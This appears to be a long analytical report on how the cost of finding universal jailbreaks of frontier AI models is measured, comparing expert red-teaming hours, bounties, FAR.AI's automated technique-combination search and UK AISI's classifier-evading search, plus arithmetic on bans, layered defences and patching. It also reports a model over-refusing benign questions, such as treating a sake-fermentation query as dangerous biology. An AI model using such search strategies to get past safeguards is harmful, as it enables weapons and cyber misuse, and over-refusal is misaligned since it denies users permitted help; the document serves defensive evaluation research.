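If attack methods and safeguards both become twice as effective, the hours needed to find a universal jailbreak stay the same. Constant times can therefore mean that defence has stalled, or that attack and defence are improving at the same rate. AISI could distinguish the two by attacking an old system again with its current methods. If it now broke GPT-5.5's original safeguards in one hour instead of six, then a six-hour result on a new system would show about a sixfold improvement in defence.

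The distinction matters a great deal for the claim that strong optimization defeats safeguards. If a defence has to keep improving just to keep the time needed to find a universal jailbreak at six hours, it would fail quickly against a searcher that improved faster than the defenders could. The distinction matters less for a company deciding whether its model is safe to release, since the model will face attackers using today's methods.

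Astra might extend the series, but OpenAI's account of its safeguards describes no jailbreak testing by AISI. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI says it invested further in the model's own resistance and in connecting evidence across conversations. Four private red-teaming firms then found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required an attack to unlock forbidden behaviour without making the model much less capable. Private firms had found weaknesses in GPT-5.6 that OpenAI had to fix, so the effort needed to find a jailbreak may have risen again. However, OpenAI did not publish how many hours the firms spent on either model, and its own searches found additional jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits.

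### Comparing biology with cyber

The similar times of six hours for cyber and seven for biology may represent quite different achievements, because a company has to leave much more of cybersecurity open. Finding a flaw in software is the first step both in attacking it and in repairing it, and OpenAI lets ordinary users look for vulnerabilities in code under human direction. The activities it forbids include large-scale automated searches for vulnerabilities and chained attacks on other people's live systems. Whether a request is allowed may depend on who owns the software, which the classifier usually can't check.

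OpenAI's own measurements suggest that its monitors are less reliable at detecting high-risk cases in cyber than in biology. On deliberately difficult test sets, the GPT-5.6 monitoring system flagged 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of high-risk cyber cases, so it missed about 5% and 19% respectively. The sets contain different examples, so the nearly fourfold difference in miss rates is only a rough guide, but one would expect a higher rate for cyber given the overlap between attacking software and repairing it.

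The goals of the attacks differ too. In the biology comparison, AISI needed the model to answer questions, while in the cyber tests it also needed the model to carry out long tasks while safeguards monitored every turn. With Fable 5, AISI got the model to answer questions within hours but did not reliably get it to carry out long tasks. The measured time to a universal jailbreak could therefore differ severalfold depending on which goal counts as success.

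The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include OpenAI and Anthropic, has drafted a common scale for rating cyber jailbreaks, as described in Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The scale covers much of the same ground as the draft Anthropic described after Fable 5 was suspended. Of its four scores, the one for how easily someone could discover a jailbreak is closest to AISI's expert hours. The scale compares a jailbreak with the tools already available, so the same jailbreak could get a lower rating in 2028 than in 2026. This makes sense for deciding which flaws to fix first, but it makes it harder to track whether safeguards are getting stronger. The Forum is still taking comments on the draft and advises against relying on it yet.

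### Every system broken

By December 2025, AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it had tested. OpenAI's account of GPT-5.6 shows the pattern continuing in 2026. Many of these systems had weak defences, so their failure is unsurprising. Only the few heavily defended systems are relevant to the existence version of the optimization claim, and human testers jailbroke those too, in less than a day of work. Fable 5 comes closest to being an exception.

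These times also fit Coral's 24-hour forecast uncomfortably well. The bounties and the public challenge took hundreds or thousands of hours, but most of those hours came from people with less practice and information than AISI's testers. The longest published time AISI has recorded for reaching a universal jailbreak is a little over seven hours.

AISI nevertheless considers the improvement important, for a reason that holds even if every safeguard can be broken. The cost of building a model with a given level of ability falls quickly, so a dangerous ability that first appears in one or two closely guarded models will later appear in many others, some of them poorly guarded. Strong safeguards on the most capable models delay the point at which that ability becomes cheap and widely available. AISI calls the time before that point an "adaptation buffer", during which governments and companies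 can strengthen their defences against the ability itself.

The length of the buffer depends partly on open-weight models, which safeguards can't protect. AISI cites outside estimates that the best open-weight models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones in late 2025. If that gap holds for a particular dangerous ability, even a perfect safeguard on the leading closed model would delay access to it by less than a year, unless open-model developers kept that ability out of their releases.

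## Automated searches and what they cost

An automated attack is easier to price than an expert's time. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimates the dollar cost of finding a universal jailbreak for four leading models. The researchers work at FAR.AI, the research organisation that had earlier tested ChatGPT agent. In the week of 13 July 2026, they ran the same attacks on xAI's Grok 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

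### How FAR.AI searched

The team collected 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program picked 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red teamer put together another 500 from techniques that tend to work. The team tested each model against all 1,500 combinations.

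There were 72 requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half asked for technical details without giving a reason, and half stated a harmful purpose openly. To save money, the researchers first tried each combination on eight requests per domain and dropped it from any domain where it worked on fewer than four. They tried the remaining combinations on 24 new requests, again requiring at least half to succeed, and ran those that passed on all 72.

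A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of a domain's requests, or 54 out of 72. Automated graders checked that each answer complied, stayed on topic and contained enough specific detail, but not that it was accurate. Anthropic's test is stricter about consistency because it requires a jailbreak to work on all eight questions. A jailbreak with an independent 75% chance of working on each question would work on all eight only about 10% of the time.

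### From the price of a try to the price of a jailbreak

The simplest estimate divides what FAR.AI spent on a model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. For Grok, 63 of the 1,000 random combinations were universal in at least one domain, so an attacker would have to test about 16 combinations to find one. Each combination needed at least 40 tries, eight in each domain. At about 9 cents a try, each combination cost roughly $3.65, and 16 cost about $58. Timm and colleagues don't report the 9-cent figure, but it follows from their other figures. It is slightly too high because promising combinations received more than 40 tries.

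| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-guided combinations | Average cost by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated floor of $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated floor of $14,200 |

Expertise made a large difference on the two weaker models. About 77% of the expert's combinations were universal for Grok and 46% for Gemini, compared with 6.3% and 1.8% of the random ones. Somebody with the expert's list would usually find a working combination in one or two attempts. The dollar figures exclude the cost of acquiring that expertise and building FAR.AI's tools.

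They also depend heavily on the definition of cost. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI gives a price of $24 for Grok in cyber alone. Timm and colleagues also model a careful attacker who wants one jailbreak and needs to be confident that it is reliable. This attacker tries each combination on eight requests and, if at least four succeed, on 95 more. The estimated cost is

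$$c\,(8+95s)\times\frac{1}{w}\times r,$$

where $c$ is the price of a try, $s$ is the share of combinations that pass the first check, and $w$ is the average chance that a combination passes both checks. The factor $r$ raises the cost when the successful combinations are near-copies of each other. With invented values of 9 cents for $c$, 7% for $s$, 2% for $w$ and 1.5 for $r$, each combination takes about 15 tries and the total comes to about $99.

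Grok's cyber safeguards cost $206 to beat by this method. An attacker who skipped the first check and ran the full test on every combination would pay $954. The highest of the three prices for this same weakness is 40 times the lowest. The order of the models is more reliable, since it stayed the same when Timm and colleagues varied the assumptions behind the estimate.

FAR.AI's announcement also describes the $58 attack as working in every domain. The technical results don't support that, because the figure counts jailbreaks that were universal in at least one domain, and no combination was universal for Grok in biology.

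### Why biology held on every model

Gemini had no universal jailbreaks in biology either. FAR.AI's baseline test, which sent the requests without any jailbreak, gives some idea why. Google's systems blocked at least 97% of the biology requests before Gemini began to answer, but none of the requests about explosives, radiological and nuclear weapons, or cyber. Grok showed a similar pattern, blocking over 80% of biology requests at this stage. It also blocked 39% of chemistry requests, yet chemistry was the cheapest domain for finding a reliable Grok jailbreak, at $102, which suggests that blocking some plain requests does little to stop someone who varies them.

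But early blocking can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI's systems stopped almost none of the chemistry requests before GPT-5.6 Sol started answering, and FAR.AI still found no universal jailbreak for chemistry. The model's own refusals, or checks on its answers, must have stopped the attacks.

Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, gave two reasons for the gap between domains in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. Companies started with biology, he said, and safeguards take about a year to get ready for use. He also thinks the line between harmless and dangerous requests is clearer in biology than in chemistry, where much of the sensitive manufacturing knowledge has ordinary industrial uses. Results for Grok fit the first explanation. The expert's combinations included ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, while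 the newer model did no better in the other four domains.

Claude Fable 5 blocked every baseline request in every domain before answering. This strictness also made it less useful to ordinary users. Gleave once asked it how sake is fermented, and the system treated this as a biology question and passed him to a weaker model. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 about three weeks before Anthropic relaxed the model's biology safeguards, so the result may not hold for the later version.

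### What the $14,200 floor means

The $14,200 figure for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is a calculated floor, not an amount anyone spent to break them. As with the 2024 bounty, finding no universal jailbreaks only limits how common they can be. If about 0.3% of the combinations were universal, a random search of 1,000 would still find none 5% of the time. At that 0.3% rate, an attacker would test about 334 combinations on average before finding one. Timm and colleagues multiply this number by the cost of testing each combination to get the floor.

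If the 1,000 combinations were representative of the 100 million possible ones, as many as 300,000 universal jailbreaks could exist without contradicting the result. The calculation applies only to combinations of FAR.AI's 67 techniques, so a new technique could cost much less or much more to find.

The floor is also a lower limit on the average cost, so a lucky attacker could spend less. If the average were $14,200, about one attacker in four would succeed for $4,100 or less. Timm and colleagues nonetheless describe the floor as the least that an attacker would have to spend, with 95% confidence.

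The size of the floor is also questionable. Timm and colleagues give the same $14,200 for an attacker who drops most combinations after eight tries and for one who gives every combination the full test of 103. When hardly anything passes the first check, the first attacker should pay far less. For Gemini in chemistry, the early check reduced the estimate from $3,300 to $307. If $14,200 is the right floor without that check, the floor with it would be nearer $1,100, which is about 11 times the $102 estimated for Grok in chemistry rather than about 140 times. The same floor also appears for Grok and Gemini in biology, although a try on Grok cost no more than about 9 cents, so it looks like a common cap on the estimates rather than a figure worked out for each model. The two stronger models are clearly harder to break with these techniques, but FAR.AI's description of the gap as "over a hundredfold"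 may be too high for an attacker who searches efficiently.

Grading errors could have hidden some jailbreaks. In a sample of 600 answers, the automated graders missed about 24% of those that human reviewers judged successful, and 33% in biology. If they missed a third of successes at random, even a biology jailbreak that worked every time would score only 67% on average, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The misses probably weren't random, since the graders also missed 27% in explosives and still found many universal jailbreaks there. Still, the zeros in biology are less certain than they look. Missed successes are less likely to explain the zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol across all domains. After a second review, the human reviewers counted none of the sample's 200 answers from earlier Anthropic and OpenAI models as successful.

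### Attacks that adapt

FAR.AI fixed all its combinations in advance and left out attacks that adapt to the target's answers. Its random search is therefore close to the simplest case in *Optimization Amplifies*, where each try has the same chance of success and the searcher learns nothing. The expert's combinations had a higher chance per try, but they were also fixed and used the same techniques. They mostly succeeded in the domains where random search had already done well. This overlap shows that a cheap search can locate the weak points a somewhat better one will exploit, but we can infer little from it about what a different kind of search would find.

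Attackers who adapt often do much better. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes tests of 15 closed models by Cisco, which sells AI security products. Cisco compared about 30,000 single prompts with nearly 7,000 attacks that developed over a conversation. Moving from single prompts to conversations raised the success rate from about 18% to 73% against Gemini 3 Pro, from a few percent to nearly 25% against GPT-5.4, and from a few percent to between 11% and 16% against Anthropic's models.

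But adapting did not always help. Amazon's three Nova models resisted attacks made over a conversation better than single-prompt attacks, and one of them had the lowest conversational attack success rate of all the models, at about 8%. Cisco's percentages can't be compared with FAR.AI's because Cisco measured how often individual attacks succeeded, which is a much easier standard to meet than a universal jailbreak.

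In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported a closer test of the strongest safeguards. An automated search beat Anthropic's classifiers for about $330 in queries and OpenAI's for about $210. The search took months to develop and ran on accounts exempt from bans. Both companies have since added countermeasures, so the same search might now cost more or fail.

There is also direct evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol has universal jailbreaks, despite FAR.AI's zero. AISI's human experts found several in cyber before release, with better access than an ordinary attacker would have. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, co-written by one of the researchers behind the leaderboard, also counts GPT-5.6 Sol among the models for which people have found universal jailbreaks.

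In July 2026, the pseudonymous jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator reportedly claimed to have broken all the leading models. No company or testing institute appears to have confirmed the claim.

Gleave thinks a determined expert needs weeks to break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. He worked on attacks against AI systems for a decade and, for most of that time, doubted that defenders could solve the problem. He now believes that, with the right technology, defenders have the advantage in stopping models from giving detailed, extended help with harmful requests. Changes too small for a person to see can fool an image classifier, but a jailbroken language model has to understand the harmful request and write thousands of words in response without any monitor noticing.

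This is a serious argument against treating every safeguard as equally fragile, made by someone who used to hold the opposite view. But it concerns closed models with several working monitors, and FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break a leading open-weight model. The leaderboard also offers the argument only limited support, because it left out the attacks that would test those monitors hardest.

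FAR.AI promised to update the leaderboard as new models came out, but by early December 2026 it did not seem to have published a newer table. The July prices therefore describe models that their makers have since replaced or updated. Gray Swan, which ran Anthropic's cyber bounty, has launched a tracker that covers some newer models. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the tracker showed that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. The article does not include the cost of finding a jailbreak.

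### OpenAI's search for its own jailbreaks

A company can run the same kind of search before release and fix what it finds. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU hours, measured in Nvidia A100 equivalents, searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. A single A100 would need about 80 years to do that much work. OpenAI gives no dollar cost, but at an assumed rental price of $1 to $2 per GPU hour, the search would have cost $0.7 million to $1.4 million, or roughly 50 to 100 times FAR.AI's floor.

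OpenAI tested the best jailbreak from this search on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks using the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With the safeguards on, it solved 10.0%. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the jailbreak's success rate fell to zero.

Even a 10% success rate required the jailbreak to get past the safeguards very reliably, because OpenAI's test involved hundreds of interactions. If a task took 200 interactions and the safeguards had the same independent chance of catching each one, catching only about 1% of interactions would have reduced the success rate from 83% to 10%. This supports OpenAI's view that long tasks are easier to protect, since even a small chance of detection adds up. A modest improvement in the jailbreak could also have raised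 its success rate a great deal. Under the same assumptions, if the safeguards had caught 0.5% of interactions, the success rate would have been about 30%.

OpenAI has also trained a model, GPT-Red, specifically to attack other models. *GPT-Red* (2026) explains that existing red-teaming methods did not scale well enough. So far, the model is strongest at prompt injection, and OpenAI's published account of the search for universal jailbreaks does not mention GPT-Red.

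That account leaves out how many universal jailbreaks the search found, how much computing each one took, and whether any worked in biology. It also gives the result after the fixes only for the best jailbreak, which is weak evidence about other jailbreaks. OpenAI planned to keep running automated searches after release. A second search of the same size, run from scratch against the strengthened safeguards, would show whether the fixes had made new jailbreaks harder to find, but OpenAI does not report one.

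## What attacker cost measures in these cases

Testers have reported attacker cost in hours, queries and dollars, and the conditions of their tests differ as much as the units.

| Test | Attacker and access | Feedback | Did the defence change during the test? | Bar for success | Effort | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic bounty, 2024 | 183 active invited participants, through developer interfaces | Which answers passed, for most of the programme | No change reported | All ten questions at half detail | About 4,720 hours | None, apart from one through a deployment mistake |
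| Anthropic challenge, February 2025 | Members of the public; 339 passed a level | Instant automatic grade | No | One method for all eight questions | About 3,700 hours and 300,000 chats | One |
| Later Anthropic bounty, separate classifiers | Bounty participants | Not published in detail | No change reported | All eight questions at half detail | 695,000 queries | Four |
| Later Anthropic bounty, production system | Bounty participants | Sample questions with their rubrics | No change reported | All eight questions at half detail | About 1,736 hours and 198,000 queries | None |
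| AISI experts on GPT-5.6, 2026 | Professional testers who could see part of the system's workings | How the classifiers labelled each attempt | Yes, between rounds | Worked across malicious cyber queries; no percentage published | Often a few hours | At least one in every round |
| AISI automated search on Anthropic's classifiers, 2026 | A program, on accounts exempt from bans | Only whether the system blocked an input | No change reported | Detailed answers to new questions | About $330 and 660,000 queries | Found |
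| FAR.AI leaderboard, July 2026 | A program running 1,500 fixed combinations | None used to improve an attack | No change reported | 75% of 72 requests in a domain | $58 for Grok, $278 for Gemini | Found on two of four models |

In all of these tests, graders judged the answers, and nobody had to act on them. As far as the published accounts show, no company stopped a search by banning the attacker, though companies would try to do so in ordinary service.

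The attackers' skill and information varied widely, so the hours measure the attackers at least as much as the defences.

The thresholds for success are also hard to compare. In its automated search, UK AISI scored answers by whether they contained specific technical details. The jailbreak alone raised the average score against Anthropic's system from 0% to 25.5%, and adding basic prompting raised it to 68%. Anthropic confirmed that the attack would have met the threshold in its bug bounty.

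### Developing, finding and reusing a jailbreak

Attacker cost may include developing a method, using that method to find a jailbreak that works on a particular system, and each later use of the jailbreak. Headline figures often mix these costs or leave one out.

AISI's automated search took months of research to develop, but one successful run against Anthropic's classifiers cost about $330. The resulting jailbreak worked on harmful questions that the search had never used, so further questions cost little more than ordinary queries. Some questions needed several attempts, and taking the best of 50 answers to each question raised the average score from 68% to 80.4%.

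If development costs $D$, each jailbreak costs $F$ to find and each use costs $R$, an attacker who finds $n$ jailbreaks and uses them $m$ times spends

$$D+nF+mR.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the months of research cost $45,000 in salaries. The first jailbreak then costs $45,330 and the next one $330. If a patch blocks only the first jailbreak, the attacker has to spend another $330. A countermeasure that defeats the whole method could send the attacker back to months of research. UK AISI doubts that better classifiers alone would defeat its method, because the method is a general search rather than a single trick. Nobody has published the cost of a run since Anthropic and OpenAI added countermeasures.

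Publishing a method reduces the development work for everyone else, though not always to zero. A researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce AISI's search, even with AISI's help. AISI withheld some details from the public version, so an outsider would probably need longer.

FAR.AI's $58 for Grok leaves out development costs too. Timm and colleagues say that for an attacker without their tools, their prices show relative difficulty rather than what the attacker would actually pay. The missing cost may be modest in this case, because according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, some of the successful jailbreaks used building blocks that a person could find online in about fifteen minutes. But getting 67 techniques to work together and building reliable graders must have taken much longer.

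Expert hours also combine different kinds of work. Of AISI's two biology timings, ten minutes was the time needed to reuse an attack, while seven hours covered inventing one and getting it to work, but not the years the expert spent learning how. The total hours for the bounties include time spent by people who were learning as they went and people who never succeeded.

Reusing a jailbreak takes almost no effort until the company patches it. Anyone who saw the early "Do Anything Now" prompt could copy it and, as the think tank CNAS (2026) points out, add it to almost any request.

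The longer a jailbreak lasts, the less search time an attacker spends per answer. One participant needed 100 hours to find a universal jailbreak of Anthropic's exchange classifier. If an attacker used such a jailbreak for 50 questions a day and Anthropic blocked it after 20 days, each of the 1,000 answers would have taken six minutes of searching. If Anthropic blocked it after one day, each answer would have taken two hours. Faster patching would have increased the search time per answer twentyfold without making jailbreaks any harder to find.

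The company has to learn about a jailbreak before it can respond, and an attacker who keeps the jailbreak private and avoids attention may be able to use it for a long time. Reporting programmes, such as the one Anthropic opened in July 2026 for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, help only when the person who finds a jailbreak wants to report it.

### People and machines, query by query

Anthropic's contests and AISI's automated search can be compared roughly by how many tries they needed.

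| Search against Anthropic's classifiers | Tries | Universal jailbreaks | Tries per universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, February 2025 challenge | 300,000 chats | 1 | 300,000 |
| People, separate classifiers | 695,000 queries | 4 | 174,000 |
| People, exchange classifier | 226,000 queries | 1 | 226,000 |
| People, two-stage and production systems | 767,000 queries | 0 | None found |
| AISI's automated search | 660,000 queries | 1 successful run | 660,000 |

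Altogether, people found six universal jailbreaks in about two million tries, or one every 330,000. The machine needed about twice as many, but each cost only about a twentieth of a cent. In the challenge, the 339 people who passed a level averaged one chat every 44 seconds. At $20 an hour, about what the 2024 bounty paid per hour of work, each chat would cost 25 cents, or roughly 500 times as much as a machine query, so on these figures the machine's advantage was its lower cost per try.

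The program did use the results of its earlier attempts. UK AISI reports that random search failed entirely, even against basic classifiers, so a program guessing at random would have needed far more than 660,000 queries. People seem to have learned more from each attempt, perhaps because they understood the questions and often knew how an answer had scored, while the program's only feedback was whether the system had blocked an input.

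But this comparison is loose. A chat can contain several queries, and the searches involved different versions of the classifiers and different questions. The people had to get past the model's own refusals as well as the classifiers. AISI's program attacked only the classifiers, and the researchers got past the refusals with a basic jailbreak that a person had found. That should have made the program's task easier.

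The totals also differ in how much failed effort they include. The human totals for the later bounties include participants who found nothing, but the challenge's 300,000 chats leave out participants who never passed a level. The machine's total covers only one successful run and excludes any experiments during the months of development. If AISI had needed nine more runs of the same length to get the method working, including them would have brought the total to 6.6 million queries.

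Because of chance, one success in 300,000 chats also fits a true average of anywhere from about 54,000 to 12 million chats per jailbreak, by the same constant-rate calculation as before. The price difference is more certain than the difference in tries, because the machine's queries would still be about 50 times cheaper even if the estimated value of a person's time were ten times too high.

AISI's search took about 800,000 queries and $210 against OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. OpenAI has not published how many queries participants sent in its GPT-5 bounty, so there is no human figure for comparison.

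An attacker's effort can depend more on the target than on whether a person or a machine does the searching. FAR.AI's random search needed about 640 tries for each universal jailbreak of Grok, roughly a thousandth of what AISI's more sophisticated search needed against Anthropic's classifiers. FAR.AI set a lower bar for success and required a jailbreak to be universal in only one of five domains, but those differences seem unlikely to explain a factor of a thousand.

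### How bans turn queries into accounts

A search that depends on cheap queries needs somewhere to send them, and UK AISI says that repeated flags would probably get a standard account banned. If a search makes $Q$ queries, the safeguards flag a share $f$ of them, and the company bans an account after $b$ flags, the attacker needs about

$$\frac{Qf}{b}$$

accounts. Suppose that the safeguards flag half of the 660,000 queries and the company bans an account after 50 flags. The search would use up 6,600 accounts. At an invented price of $10 for each new account, they would cost $66,000, or 200 times the price of the queries.

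The same rule would add little to an expert's costs. At the challenge's pace of one chat every 44 seconds, an expert working for six hours would send about 490 queries. If the safeguards flagged half of those, the expert would need five accounts, costing $50. Bans therefore remove much of the advantage a machine gets from cheap queries, but they barely raise the cost of a search that needs few queries.

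An account might cost less than $10 for someone who buys stolen accounts in bulk, and much more if the company asked for a passport. A company that recognised the same attacker behind several accounts could also ban them together, before each had reached its limit. UK AISI recommends this kind of monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many exchanges instead of judging each one separately.

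Companies can't make $b$ very small without banning honest customers. Anthropic's production classifiers flagged about one query in 2,000, so a customer who sent 10,000 ordinary queries would expect five flags. A limit of 50 would leave that customer safe, while a limit of five would ban them more often than not. People in some fields would be flagged more often. Anthropic's 2025 system wrongly refused 26% of a set of graduate-level chemistry questions. At that rate, a student asking such questions would collect 50 flags in about 190 questions. A person or another model would have to check the flagged queries before the company banned anyone.

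### When layers multiply the cost and when they only add to it

Layered safeguards can work like either of two combination locks, each with three wheels of ten digits. One gives no sign until all three digits are right, so a thief may have to try 1,000 combinations. The other clicks when a wheel reaches its right digit, so the thief can solve the wheels one at a time and needs at most 30 tries.

Suppose a random attempt has a chance $p_1$ of getting past the classifiers and an independent chance $p_2$ of getting past the model's refusals. An attacker who can see only whether the whole attempt succeeded needs, on average,

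$$\frac{1}{p_1p_2}$$

tries. An attacker who can beat each layer separately and combine the results needs only

$$\frac{1}{p_1}+\frac{1}{p_2}.$$

With chances of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, that is 100,000 tries in one case and 1,100 in the other.

The costs add only if the attacker can tell which layer blocked an attempt and the solutions still work when combined. Both conditions held in UK AISI's automated search. The researchers beat the classifiers with the program, beat the refusals with a separate jailbreak, and used the two together. UK AISI says jailbreaks for the refusals are much easier to develop, so the refusals added little to the total cost.

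In the 2024 bounty, solutions often did not work together, because rewording a question to get past the classifiers could also stop it from getting the forbidden answer. If only one in 20 pairs of solutions worked together, and the attacker had to find a new pair after each failure, the 1,100 tries in the example would become 22,000.

A company can make the effort of beating several layers of safeguards move towards multiplying, instead of adding up, by hiding which layer blocked a request. OpenAI instead showed AISI the GPT-5.6 classifiers' verdicts, for good reason. No test has measured how much longer an outsider would need without those verdicts.

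A second layer of defense adds less to the attacker's effort when it shares a weakness with the first, because one trick can get past both. Cunningham and colleagues measured this overlap by comparing how their classifiers ranked the same jailbreak attempts. The probe and an external classifier agreed less than two external classifiers did, so adding the probe should catch more of the attacks that an external classifier misses than adding a second external classifier would. But in the production system, the external classifier checks only what the probe flags, so an attacker needs to beat only the probe alone or the combined score, whichever is easier.

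A similar rule applies across companies, because an attacker whom one model refuses can try another, as the press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) points out. Strong safeguards on three models do not raise the cost of breaking the fourth, and an attacker who needs only the abilities of the weakest-guarded model has to pay only to break that one. In July 2026, Grok was the weakest-guarded model for several kinds of request. In biology, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak on any of the four models, so an attacker had no cheap alternative among them.

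### Lost capability as a cost

A jailbreak can also leave the attacker with a less capable model. Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks from their early tests to Claude Opus 4 and measured its score on GPQA Diamond, a subset of the GPQA science questions. The score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under the first attack and to 49% under the second. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing would score 25%. The first attack therefore left the model with about 15% of its advantage over guessing, and the second left it with about half.

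An attacker might prefer a jailbreak that took twice as long to find if it preserved the model's ability, especially on a subject where they could not check the answers. A measure of attacker cost that counts every successful jailbreak equally does not account for how much ability each one preserves.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that jailbreaks reduced benchmark performance by an average of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but only 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum effort, and about 2% for Opus under the strongest attack. Companies therefore can't count on a jailbreak making their best models much less useful. Small losses might still matter in long projects. If a jailbreak made each step 2% less likely to succeed, and every step had to work, the chance of completing 50 steps would fall to about 36% of what it had been.

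### Rating discovery separately from harm

The Frontier Model Forum's draft rating, released in November 2026, scores how easily someone could find a cyber jailbreak separately from what the jailbreak lets them do. Kumari, in *Explained*, lists its four factors as capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. According to Tom's Hardware, each gets a score from 0 to 3. Capability gain and scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and discovery measure likelihood, and the scores combine into a rating from low to critical.

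A jailbreak's discovery score is 0 if finding it takes very heavy spending on model use, privileged access or specialised infrastructure, and 3 if anyone can look it up. Its deployment score is 0 if an expert has to steer the model throughout, and 3 if a novice can use it to automate an attack with little effort. The discovery score covers the resources needed to develop and find a jailbreak, and the deployment score covers much of the effort needed to reuse it. If someone posts a jailbreak online, its discovery score can quickly rise from 0 to 3 while its severity stays the same.

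Capability gain has the most weight in the rating and limits how much the other scores can change it. Being easy to find does not make a jailbreak serious if attackers could get the same help elsewhere.

Anthropic's July 2026 draft makes a similar separation. Its score for ease of weaponization assumes the attacker already has the recipe, and a separate discoverability score covers how easily they could obtain it. A jailbreak gets 0 for discoverability if it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential. Taken literally, the confidentiality condition could give a low score to a jailbreak that a second person might find next week, because it treats a secret as hard to discover.

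On either scale, the score for a cyber jailbreak found by a search like AISI's would depend on which attacker the rater had in mind. Developing the search took months and running it required ban-exempt accounts, which both suggest a score of 0. But $330 is not heavy spending, and someone who already had the program and enough accounts could find another jailbreak cheaply.

How long a jailbreak would keep working also matters. Anthropic's draft lets raters raise the overall level when a company has no quick way to fix the weakness. The published accounts of the Forum's draft, which is open for comment until 21 December 2026, mention no such adjustment.

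## Whether rising cost counts against the claim

A universal jailbreak of a well-defended model takes more effort to find now than it did in 2022, by every measure testers have used. This may be evidence against the claim that strong optimization defeats safeguards, or it may show only that human search is a weak form of optimization.

### The argument that hard jailbreaks are counterevidence

The argument starts from what supporters of the claim have implied, which is that a competent attacker should get through quickly, however many layers of defence a company adds. On ChatGPT's first day, Mowshowitz concluded that trying to restrict a model the way ChatGPT was restricted was futile. In MIRI's dialogue, Coral gives little credit to a designer who stacks one flawed defence on another.

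Companies then did roughly what Coral warns against by putting imperfect classifiers around models with imperfect refusal training. Sharma and colleagues claim only that the few jailbreaks that get past the classifiers take far more effort to find. Nobody at Anthropic or OpenAI claims that these layers block every jailbreak.

The effort rose where companies had added layers of safeguards and stayed low elsewhere. Davies needed about five hours to break one model on biology and only ten minutes on other subjects.

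The argument also depends on the attackers having tried hard, and many did. Anthropic offered them up to $35,000, and in the February challenge it graded their answers immediately and left the classifiers unchanged all week. If people with these advantages still needed thousands of hours, flawed safeguards can take a lot of work to beat. This result is more likely if the claim is false than if it is true, so it is evidence against the claim.

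The argument is weakest in its first and last steps. It starts from a forecast that belongs to only one version of the claim, the one about effort, and it ends by treating a person who works hard as a strong optimizer.

### The weak-attacker reading

On the weak-attacker reading, all of these results are correct but none is evidence about strong optimization. Participants in the February challenge who had passed at least one level sent about 300,000 chats in a week, which is a very small search compared with what a searcher could do if it could try billions of inputs or work out in advance where a classifier is likely to be wrong. On this reading, the bounties leave us in the position of Garrabrant's experimenter, who had only ever drawn ten random numbers and so had almost no sign of what would happen with a million.

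Some defences that first looked strong have failed under later tests. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. According to *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026), such attacks got past 12 recent defences more than 90% of the time, although the original reports had given failure rates near zero. The defences were the same, but the first evaluations had used fixed sets of attacks, or searches too weak to find the flaws.

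That history is a reason to distrust good results from weak tests in general. It applies less clearly to Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems, because both companies paid people from the start to adapt their attacks to the defenses. For those systems, a stronger search for jailbreaks would more likely differ from the first tests in skill and scale.

### Who draws either inference

Few named writers use the rising cost itself to argue for or against the claim. The clearest argument that draws a conclusion about alignment from jailbreaks relies on easy jailbreaks. Jérémy Andreoletti, in *Jailbreaking is empirical evidence for inner misalignment*, treats the history of jailbreaking as a test of the view that capable models naturally come to share human values. If that view were right, he argues, a rule as simple as not helping people cause serious harm should be among the easiest to learn. Instead,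 developers patch one jailbreak and users find another. He concludes that models have learned narrow substitutes for the rule, as people who worry about inner misalignment (an AI pursuing a different goal from the one it was trained to pursue) would predict.

He says in a footnote that if developers finally solved jailbreaks, that would be only weak evidence that alignment is easy, because they would have needed years of trial and error.

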